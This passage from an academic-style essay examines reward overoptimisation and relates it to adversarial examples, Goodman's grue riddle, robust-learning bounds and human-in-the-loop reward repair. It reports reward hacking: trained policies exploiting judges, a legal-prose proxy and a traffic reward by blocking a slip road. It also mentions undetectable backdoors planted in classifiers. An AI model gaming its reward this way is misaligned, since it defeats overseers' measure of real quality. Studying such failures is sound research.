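Stronger judges limited the damage, but none produced a clear gain. The smaller model may have had little to gain in so short a run, since it did not improve with the answer key either. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about 5 percentage points with the key, on a larger set of problems. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

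Wang does not call this overoptimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because there was no initial improvement to lose. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the outset, and training made such answers more common. Cruder rewards can fail even more sharply. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a hand-written formula that scored surface features of legal prose, such as citations and Latin terms. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent while the reward climbed.

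### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance how far a reward model will hold up as optimisation increases. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest, the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of the error and the goal. Calculating the errors requires the goal as well as the proxy, but people can't write their goals as a mathematical function, so they can't calculate the distribution of errors either. Maier et al. conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, set without knowing the breaking point.

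The best-of-n experiment is evidence against the general claim. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. They forecast the whole curve, not specifically its peak, but a curve that extrapolates correctly also locates a peak further out.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold score satisfies:

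gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, under independence, provide no information about any others. The best of a limited number of draws from a bell curve is above average by only a limited amount. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), extra pressure can't raise this ceiling. If p were 1 per cent, 600 comparisons would support about 2.6 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 35 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rise to 8.7 nats, or the best of about 16,000.

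Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. These fits concern the height of the peak, whereas the recommended limit on K comes from the theorem and requires an estimate of p to apply. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual language model training to future work.

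Both forecasts rely on gold scores, which developers don't have for a real goal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions that the turning point must satisfy for best-of-n and two related methods, and an algorithm that solves for it. The algorithm doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but it does need the true reward for a sample of outputs.

That requirement weakens the argument of Maier and colleagues without refuting it. People who can't write down their standard can still apply it to examples, so developers could collect ratings at moderate pressure and extrapolate. On present evidence, though, they can't predict the turning point from the reward model before optimising. Wang tried something similar, screening eight statistics of a judge, all available before training, for how well they predicted its later failures. He settled on the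 best one before testing it on three new judges. The test was inconclusive, and the statistic did no better than an ordinary measure of the judge's accuracy.

Extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Wahi notes that the true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For instance, if the proxy differs from the true reward only by a constant, the true reward has no turning point. The timing of the peak can also vary between systems. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, with one size of reasoning grader, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked at about training step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320. The smaller writers peaked at around step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

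Human ratings raise a problem that a gold model does not. If the sceptic is right, a rater who judges a strange output is extending the standard rather than reporting what it already required. Developers could still fit a curve to those ratings and find its peak, but the peak's location would depend partly on how the raters chose to extend the standard.

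## Are adversarial examples real cases of Goodman's riddle?

Image classifiers, which are networks that assign images to classes such as cat or dog, make a cleaner test case than reward models because people can usually see at once what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the classifier labels it differently, although people see no relevant change. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a famous case in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A network that had recognised the panda then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

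Attackers find such images by optimisation, starting from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels in the direction that most raises the network's score for a wrong class, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Unlike a reward maximiser, an attacker deliberately looks for an image that the network and people label differently. The network and people agree about which images show cats on nearly all ordinary photographs, just as "green" and Goodman's "grue" both apply to every emerald examined so far. How closely the two cases resemble each other depends on what the network has learned to detect.

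### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the images. Many researchers had thought that adversarial examples exposed flaws in the network, such as overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data).

Their definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function from images to numbers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

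E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature, in their sense, passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose an image consisted of only two measurements. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Either one identifies every animal. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.1 can lower a cat's first measurement only to 0.9, but can change its second from +0.05 to −0.05, the value for a dog. Once rescaled, the two measurements correlate equally well with the label, so training only for accuracy does not favour the first.

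Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to separate the two kinds of feature in real images. They first produced a robust network by adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. For each training image, they then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the robust network represented the two in nearly the same way, and they gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The resulting "robust" dataset should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. They built a "non-robust" dataset the same way, using an ordinary network.

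| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Standard training on the robust dataset gave considerable protection, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method.

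The relabelled-images experiment was more surprising. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. Spread evenly over an image, the change would move each colour value by about 1 per cent of its range. In one version every class moved to the next on the list, so a picture of a cat was labelled "deer". To people, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. When the new labels were chosen at random, the figure was 63.3 per cent. On a set of larger photographs, the figures were 64.4 per cent with the shifted labels and 87.9 per cent with the random ones.

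A network that had learned from what people see in the relabelled pictures would have classified ordinary cats as deer and scored close to zero. The new network must have learned something about deer from the faint changes that made the first network classify pictures as deer. As a check, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robust network, on which small changes have little effect, and accuracy in the version with shifted labels was only 5.8 per cent.

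### Features, bugs and shortcuts

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) described the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a new model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the comparison but thought it supported them. If a moderately accurate model labels a horse on grass as a frog, a second model trained on that mistake can still learn the real association between frogs and green backgrounds. A model can learn from another's errors only if they contain this kind of information.

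Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether some of the accuracy came from features that people do see, since small changes towards a random class can add faint traces of them. Goh found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy in one version of the experiment. This weakens the results with random labels but barely affects those with shifted labels, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

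*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) poses a more serious challenge. Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same task and searched for changes to images that fooled the target network but not the other ten. These attacks fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard attacks. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images, the new network gave ordinary images the correct label 2.5 per cent of the time and the shifted label 75.9 per cent of the time, so it had learned from what people see. Even with standard attacks, his results were mixed. Under one limit on the size of the change, the new network gave the shifted label more often (40.4 per cent) than the correct one (23.7 per cent).

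He also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images were almost uniformly black or white, with some noise, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. A simple rule classifies them correctly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when a network was trained until it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image.

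Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist, only to claim that removing them would leave the useful non-robust features in place. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed. If an altered image also shifted the other four networks' predictions, they counted it as exploiting a shared feature. If it barely shifted them, they counted it as a bug. When each colour value could change by at most 3/255, about 40 per cent of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs. With a limit of 8/255, almost none were. At the lower limit, a training method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the network's parameters cut the share of bugs to 16 per cent, but shared features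 remained as easy to manipulate as before.

Interference between features could also produce either kind of adversarial example. A network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features, so a change aimed at one feature can disturb another. On this test, the disturbance would look like a feature if networks trained from different seeds assign features to shared neurons in similar ways, and like a bug if they don't.

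Other work questions how real the shared features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features in networks that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. The features were of little use there, and the paper describes them as shortcuts specific to one way of learning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes some of them seem less alien by distinguishing accidents of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with features people recognise. By 2026, researchers had good evidence that networks use predictive patterns people don't notice, but much less evidence that those patterns are properties of cats and dogs rather than of collections of labelled photographs.

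### How close is the analogy with grue?

Nakkiran remarks that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, given a feature that tracks cats, we can define a second feature that has the same value on every image a camera might produce and the opposite value on all others. No number of photographs will distinguish the two. Nakkiran does not mention Goodman, but the construction is the same as grue's, with the limits of ordinary photography in place of a date. He uses the point to criticise the definition of non-robust features given by Ilyas and colleagues, which he considers empty because every dataset has such features under it.

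*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a milder version, a feature that mixes a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. In a shorter article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner calls these mixtures gerrymandered in the way grue is. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that such mixtures cannot explain the experiment with shifted labels. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the result would attach the useful part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The networks in the experiment succeeded on ordinary images, so they must have learned more than such mixtures.

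Non-robust features differ from grue mainly in that they keep predicting the labels of photographs the network has never seen. People who expect the next emerald to be grue will be wrong after the date in the definition, even if nobody tampers with the emerald. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its past instances support applying it to new cases, so non-robust features look projectible by his standard.

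However, a feature's success on new photographs does not show that it will work on altered images. Someone who set aside half the emeralds and examined them just before the critical date would find that all of them were grue. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set has the same limitation, because it contains only ordinary photographs. The feature does project from some ordinary photographs to others, which is more than accident. But the training labels fit both "ordinary photographs with this pattern show cats" and "images with this pattern show cats", and the first may be a sound generalisation even though the second is false.

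Adversarial examples that are bugs in Nakkiran's sense are closer to grue than those that come from non-robust features. With bugs, the network's labels agree with ours on nearly all ordinary images but differ at points the data don't cover, and the differences carry no information about anything else. With non-robust features, the network has found a second property that does accompany cats in photographs, and people object to letting it outweigh the first. This is more like a birdwatcher who identifies a species by its song and then hears a recording.

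Even carefully chosen data may not remove the second property. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on their own version of the robust dataset, which should have taught it only features that survive attack. The network was only 2.0 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. Most of the successful attacks worked through non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network learns depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input.

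Nakkiran derives an odder consequence from the original experiment. If every training image is altered slightly towards the next class but keeps its correct label, the network will learn to call ordinary cats birds and ordinary dogs deer, even though a person checking the training data would find every cat labelled "cat". He calculates that the network would make these errors 43.7 per cent of the time.

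### Whose record of use counts?

Goodman's answer to his riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" has the better record. Buckner calls this pessimistic, because the record could reflect an accident of history. The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to support entrenchment with evolution, arguing that people find green things alike because noticing such similarities helped their ancestors survive. This argument is a separate answer to the sceptic, because it relies on the naturalness of properties rather than the history of words.

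When the learner is a network, we can judge a feature by its record of past use in prediction by humans or by the network. Non-robust features have no standing by the human record, since nobody has ever predicted anything with them, but the same is true of any property that scientists have only just discovered. They do very well by the network's record, because training strengthens whatever has helped to predict the labels so far. Ilyas and colleagues write that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

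The network also shares part of its record with other networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different designs of network on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network, which suggests that they tend to learn the same features as that network. If entrenchment is a matter of shared practice, then networks have something like entrenchment.

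Which record matters depends on the question. If someone wants to know which patterns will predict labels on the next thousand photographs, the network's record is relevant evidence, and people's inability to see the pattern is no reason to dismiss it. If someone wants to know what the label "cat" means, the human record matters more, because people introduced the label and use it to talk about animals. Goodman's riddle is about prediction, and Kripke's is about meaning. Adversarial training can be seen as a way of making the network conform to human habits. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as imposing a prior, a preference among features that doesn't come from the data, and in their experiment it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 4.4 percentage points.

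### Useful patterns that may be artefacts

Buckner asks whether science should use features that predict well but that people can't understand. By definition, an adversarial attack changes the network's classification but not ours, so the features it exploits are unnatural in Quine's sense. But Quine also expected mature science to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity. Buckner's example is protein folding, where the AlphaFold system beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Later research suggested that networks may succeed at this by detecting complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. Buckner speculates that these patterns resemble non-robust features. If so, rejecting every feature that people can't understand would mean rejecting some that are useful to science.

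The limits of human vision are another reason for caution. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. These contrasts are real and may explain which mate a bird chooses.

Buckner's alternative to both "real pattern" and "noise" is the artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is, but nothing in the scene has the shape of the flare. Buckner also gives a personal example from a cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through one forest reliably triggered the visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

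An artefact can be helpful for one purpose and misleading for another. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help time the beats, but using its peak to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious error. Buckner therefore thinks that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on what the investigator wants to know.

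He suggests that researchers classify non-robust features and find out which network designs produce them. They could also check whether changing a feature changes what it predicts. Treating the migraine, for example, would not change the forest. Finally, they could borrow triangulation from sociology, where researchers study the same question with several imperfect methods and place more trust in answers that recur.

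Later experiments provide a partial triangulation, although none was designed to test Buckner's proposal. Non-robust features recur across random seeds and network designs, which is evidence that they are not quirks of one network. But they lose most of their usefulness when the learning method changes, which suggests that they are artefacts of supervised training on labelled photographs. This conclusion is provisional, because some methods can also fail to detect a real pattern, just as we cannot see the plumage.

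### Are networks and people in a symmetrical position?

Someone might object that people have no better claim to be right than the network. We say that the network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, but by the network's standard, people fail to notice that the image has acquired the features of a gibbon. Goodman relied on a similar symmetry. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the critical date and green otherwise. Green things are then those that are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Whichever pair of words one starts with, defining the other pair requires mentioning the date.

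Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry undermines the riddle that depends on it. Suppose first that the symmetry is perfect and covers all of science. Then no fact that science can express distinguishes a green world from a grue one, and we have good reason to think that the two descriptions describe the same world. Norton compares this to a story in which all lengths and times double overnight while all masses halve. Leaving gravity aside, every law and measurement would come out as before, so he regards the doubled world as the old one in new units. We should not expect a method of induction to choose between two descriptions of the same world.

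The symmetry is imperfect for real emeralds. Gems of one type generally share a colour but not a "grue-ified" colour, and a method of induction can use that fact to prefer green. This leaves the old problem of justifying a choice among the many ways past patterns can continue, but Norton denies that Goodman has shown in advance that every such justification must fail.

Networks and people are in the second situation. One apparent asymmetry favours people only by assumption, because the alterations are "small" only by a measure that people chose, as Ilyas and colleagues stress. In the example with two measurements, a shift of 0.1 is small beside the gap of 2 between cats and dogs on the first measurement, but it is the entire gap on the second. Other facts do not depend on the chosen scale. There was a panda in front of the camera, and altering the file did not change the animal. The value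 of non-robust features also depends on the method of learning. The two sets of verdicts are therefore not the same facts in two notations.

Buckner is more doubtful that such facts are always available. Many adversarial images are artificial, and he thinks there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict. This is plausible for images that attackers generate from scratch, which look like static or abstract patterns to people, but less so for an altered photograph, which was originally taken of something in particular.

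Norton's argument does undermine one simple rule, which says that if some As are B, this supports all As being B, whatever B is. That rule can't use the facts that favour green. Norton wrote before the discovery of adversarial examples, but standard training of a classifier has a similar weakness. It favours any feature that predicts the labels. Unless somebody builds them in, it has no access to the facts that break the symmetry, which are facts about cameras, animals and what people can see.

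### From image classifiers to reward models

This part of the argument applies directly to reward models, which are also networks that learn from labels and whose training favours whatever predicts them. In the example from Gao and colleagues, length is a useful feature that an optimiser can increase without improving quality.

An adversarial image must stay close to an ordinary one, which is why people are confident of its correct label. This limit does not carry over to a language model under optimisation, which may produce answers that resemble nothing in the training data. Text also has no exact counterpart to an invisible change of pixels, since a reader can see every word, although readers may not know which words affect the score. People's judgements set the standard of correctness for adversarial images, but those judgements may be unclear in the cases that matter most for a reward.

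Earlier results on reward models give some direct support to the distinction between bugs and shared features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with each other, which suggests that part of what selection exploits is peculiar to one model, like Nakkiran's bugs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some responses misled both judges, which suggests that other errors are shared. Averaging over several reward models should help with the first kind of error but not the second.

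Neither result shows whether the exploited patterns are useful on ordinary answers. A counterpart to the relabelled-images experiment could settle that, though none seems to have been published. Researchers would take pairs of answers that people had compared, make small changes to the rejected answer in each pair until a reward model preferred it, and reverse the label. They would then train a second reward model on the reversed pairs and test it on ordinary human judgements. If it did better than chance, the first model's errors would contain information about what people prefer.

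Such a test would still treat human judgement as the standard, and people can be fooled as well. Buckner cites a study in which altered images misled people who saw them only briefly, and another in which people could guess, well above chance, which labels a network would give to adversarial images. The second study suggests that networks capture what things look like but have never learned to distinguish how a thing looks from what it is. A commenter on *ironing out the squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the worry about fooling people to values. Developers might let the training process request human ratings of how good any situation is, including very strange ones. The commenter objects that this would be slow and expensive, and "scary" if human values have adversarial examples of their own.

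## How much data or questioning would rule out the deviant readings?

No finite number of labels rules out every deviant reading. Learning theorists therefore limit the candidate readings in advance, or require the learner to succeed only on or near familiar cases. They can then calculate how many examples the learner needs.

### Succeeding on average and succeeding at the worst point

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training cases and test cases come from the same distribution. The error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a random case x whose correct label is y:

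error(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y]

A classifier with an error of 1 per cent can behave absurdly on very rare cases. Adversarially robust learning does not tolerate this near familiar cases. Each case x has a set U(x) of permitted changes, such as every image within a small distance of x, and the classifier fails on x if any changed version gets the wrong label:

robust error(f) = P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x)]

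The second definition fits a reward under optimisation better, because a search can find rare errors that barely affect an average. But it is stricter than a reward maximiser requires, since a maximiser won't select points where the error only lowers the score.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the two demands in a simple setting. Each case consists of d measurements. In one class the measurements lie around a centre θ, and in the other around −θ, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ in every measurement. The length of θ is √d, so a typical measurement would be about 1 in size without the noise. The attacker can shift every measurement by up to ε. They proved three results:

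- **Ordinary learning.** If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for an error of at most 1 per cent, with high probability. The learner treats the example as its estimate of the centre.
- **Robust learning, examples that suffice.** If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging 64ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1 per cent, with high probability.
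- **Robust learning, examples that do not suffice.** Suppose that θ is random, with each coordinate drawn from the standard bell curve, and that σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4). With at most ε²σ²/(8 log d) examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half.

The number of examples needed for robust learning grows with √d, apart from a logarithm, because σ² grows with √d in the third result. For a million measurements and an ε of 1/4, the second result gives 4,000 examples.

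That guarantee is very cautious. A direct calculation for the same d and ε, with a random θ and a much larger σ of 20, gives a better idea of the sizes involved:

| Examples averaged | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 10 | almost 0% | about 98% |
| 20 | almost 0% | about 17% |
| 30 | almost 0% | under 0.1% |

With one example, the learner's estimate of the centre is mostly noise. On an ordinary new case, the errors in a million coordinates largely cancel out. An attacker can shift each coordinate in the direction that does the most harm given the mistaken estimate, so the errors add up. Another formula in the paper implies that no algorithm given one example could bring the expected error under attack below about 28 per cent, although a cleverer one could improve on averaging. If d were 100 times as large and σ grew with d^(1/4), one example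 would still give an ordinary error of about 0.6 per cent, but reducing the error under attack to 1 per cent would take about 190 examples instead of 26.

In a second setting, where every measurement is exactly +1 or −1 and ε is below 1, one example is again enough, even under attack. Knowing the two possible values in advance replaces the extra data, because the learner can undo the attack by rounding each measurement to the nearer value. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar benefit from rounding on images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Their network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 87 per cent without an attack and 47 per cent with one.

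### Which classes of candidates a robust learner can handle

These results concern particular distributions. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that robust learning is possible under every distribution, and for any choice of permitted changes, if the set of candidate classifiers has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way, and a finite one is exactly what ordinary learning requires. For robust learning, however, the learner sometimes has to output a classifier that is not among the candidates.

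Their proof that this freedom is sometimes necessary uses candidates much like deviant readings. The candidates all give the same label to the visible points but can give the opposite label to hidden points close by. No two candidates share a hidden point. A learner that must choose one candidate can't tell from labels on the visible points which choice will fail near cases it has yet to see. A majority vote of any three candidates avoids the problem, because at most one errs at any hidden point.

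The bound on the number of examples can be large because it grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger. If the VC dimension is 10, the only general limit on the dual is that it is below 2,048. For classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, the two dimensions are of the same order.

Later work has done more to relax the need for votes than to reduce the number of examples needed. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner can stay within its set of candidates if a second, related set also has a finite VC dimension, and conjectures that in most natural cases it does. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still describes the required number of examples as sometimes exponential. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020)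 cites a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary performance.

In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant deviations in it that no efficient test of its answers will detect.

### Choosing the permitted changes already uses the intended reading

The definition of robust error assumes that no change allowed by U(x) alters the correct label. This assumption is usually safe for photographs, because nobody thinks that shifting the colours by 1 per cent turns a cat into a deer. But people know this because they understand what "cat" covers. The training labels alone do not establish it, and they are also consistent with non-robust features.

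With a reward, the choice of which changes to permit can itself decide between readings. Readings A and B score an answer by its number of details and agree up to ten. Suppose that developers treat adding one detail as a change that never makes an answer worse. This is correct under both readings for an answer with three details, but only under A for an answer with ten. Developers who permit the change everywhere have therefore chosen A, while those who permit it only up to ten have not ruled out B. Neither Schmidt and colleagues nor Montasser and colleagues discuss rewards in this way, but their bounds have the same limit in both settings. The bounds give the number of examples needed to respect a decision about which changes matter, and somebody has to make that decision first.

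The protection also extends only as far as the permitted changes, and optimised answers may lie well beyond them.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for this kind of learning in the 1990s, describes what happens without any such assumption. Suppose each case has three yes-or-no attributes, so there are eight possible cases, and a learner sees the labels of five. There are eight ways to label the other three. If all eight are equally likely, every learner labels half of the unseen cases correctly on average.

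*How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) argues that the theorem corresponds to Goodman's riddle. Machine-learning researchers often present it instead as a version of David Hume's doubt about whether past experience justifies any prediction. In Lauc's sketch of the proof, every concept that a learner learns well has a twin, which agrees with it on the training data and gives the opposite label everywhere else. The learner does worse than guessing on the twin by as much as it does better than guessing on the first concept. The first concept corresponds to "green" and the twin to "grue".

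Lauc also points out that Goodman's argument seems to construct one troublesome predicate, whereas the theorem covers all learners and all concepts. The theorem in this form also requires a set of concepts that stays the same when the cases are shuffled, and only a tiny fraction of possible sets do. An engineer can therefore reply that real tasks don't include all the twins. This is a good reason to expect learning to work, but it comes from the world or the learner, not from the labels. Montasser and colleagues' result relies on a similar restriction. With infinitely many cases, the set of all possible concepts has infinite VC dimension, so their guarantee doesn't cover the full range of candidates a sceptic can propose.

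### Asking about the cases where candidates disagree

A single question about an answer with 11 details can separate A from B, which more labels on familiar cases cannot do. When the candidates form a known, finite list and each question eliminates half of those left, 20 questions reduce a million candidates to one. The hard part is finding candidates worth comparing and cases that separate them.

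Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a way to do both. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. The method has two stages:

1. It trains several classifiers, which share most of one network, to fit the labelled photographs. It also trains them to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the system.
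2. It finds the unlabelled photographs on which the classifiers disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the classifier that does best.

One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between a classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background. A method that makes this kind of choice was tested on birds, using labelled training photographs that all showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. It reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of independently trained networks. With four labels from the new setting, it outperformed two other methods that used 128. In another task, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, one label was enough. A person could also choose without labelling any new images, by looking at which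 half of the image each classifier relied on.

Training the classifiers only to disagree would have been less useful. Lee and colleagues note that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything in the new setting while using the same features. That opposite is close to Lauc's twin. The method discourages such pairs by training for independent predictions, so the twin is ruled out by the researchers' idea of a worthwhile alternative rather than by the labels.

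The method also requires unlabelled examples of the new setting. For a reward model, these would have to include the outputs that optimisation will eventually produce, which developers may not have yet. The list of candidate readings is also always incomplete. If a person says that the eleventh detail makes an answer worse, that label eliminates A, but a third reading that follows B up to eleven details and then rises again still fits every label.

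Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on concept extrapolation, his term for how a system could extend a concept to new situations under human guidance. One of his examples is a system that has watched surgeons remove tumours and has received a score for how few cancer cells remained. Cutting with a laser and dissolving the patient in acid would both score higher than using a scalpel. The system can distinguish the two by looking at what else accompanied high scores, such as patients surviving, living for years and thanking the surgeon. If it has to preserve these features while raising the score, it can use the laser but not the acid.

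Some of the features are undesirable or irrelevant. Patients who live longer are more likely to develop dementia and pay more tax, and a system that preserved every feature would preserve those tendencies too. Armstrong proposes asking people which features the system may ignore, and describing hypothetical operations that would be even better than the real ones. The system would make small changes at first and larger ones as it learned from the replies. He warns that a capable system may describe its options in ways that people find persuasive, so it should treat their replies as noisy and biased evidence.

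### Letting the optimiser choose the question

When two readings of a reward differ, people need to answer questions only about the differing cases that optimisation reaches. Running the optimiser is one way to find them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this idea. A person writes a first reward, and the system trains a policy to maximise it. The person then compares this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A network learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

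A comparison can't show whether the better behaviour deserved a higher score or the worse one a lower score. The procedure favours lowering the worse one, because it assumes that harmful errors usually make a reward too high, and it discourages corrections where the first reward already agreed with the person. In a traffic simulation, for example, the first reward was the vehicles' average speed, and the trained policy maximised it by using self-driving cars to block a slip road so that no other vehicles could join the motorway. Across four simulated tasks, the procedure matched or outperformed every rival method within the allowed number of comparisons, and its policies were better than the reference policies. In an insulin-dosing task, however, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse.

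Readings A and B show how many comparisons such a repair can take. Suppose again that the designers mean B but the reward follows A, so the optimiser picks 100 details. A person prefers 10, and the correction lowers the score for 100. If the correction affects only that case, the optimiser picks 99 next, and it takes 90 comparisons to bring it down to 10. If the developers instead assume that quality rises to a single peak and then falls, they exclude every reading with a second peak, and seven comparisons between neighbouring numbers are enough to find the peak.

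Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, the paper also proves that once a cycle leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable on those two policies, though they may still conflict on others.

### When the person has no settled view

All these methods assume that an answer reports a preference that existed before the question was asked. This holds in the repair experiments because a program generated the preferences from a fixed true reward. The paper's notation allows ties, but none occurred. Real people may have no preference about an output unlike anything they have judged before, but they may still answer if asked.

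If annotators split evenly between two responses, the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual model of preferences, fits best with equal scores. This is true whether the annotators think the responses are equally good, hold firm but opposite views, or have no idea how to compare them. An optimiser can then move from one response to the other without losing reward.

Asking people about cases where the candidates disagree may make the problem more common. A cow in a desert is easy to label, since people know what a cow is wherever it stands. In other cases, the candidates disagree because people have never had to choose between their answers, and the kind of case cannot be judged from the size of the disagreement. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 16 cases, the number of labels that Lee and colleagues normally used, and the person answers each by tossing a coin. One classifier will still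 come out ahead about 80 per cent of the time, and about 8 per cent of the time it will win by at least 12 to 4.

Designers' answers can still be useful when they had no settled view before being asked. Designers are entitled to decide how their system should treat a new kind of case, much as a court can settle a point that the legislators never considered. Their answer adds a decision to the standard, which the system can then follow. But it is not evidence of what they meant when they collected the first labels, and they might have decided differently if the questions had come in another order.

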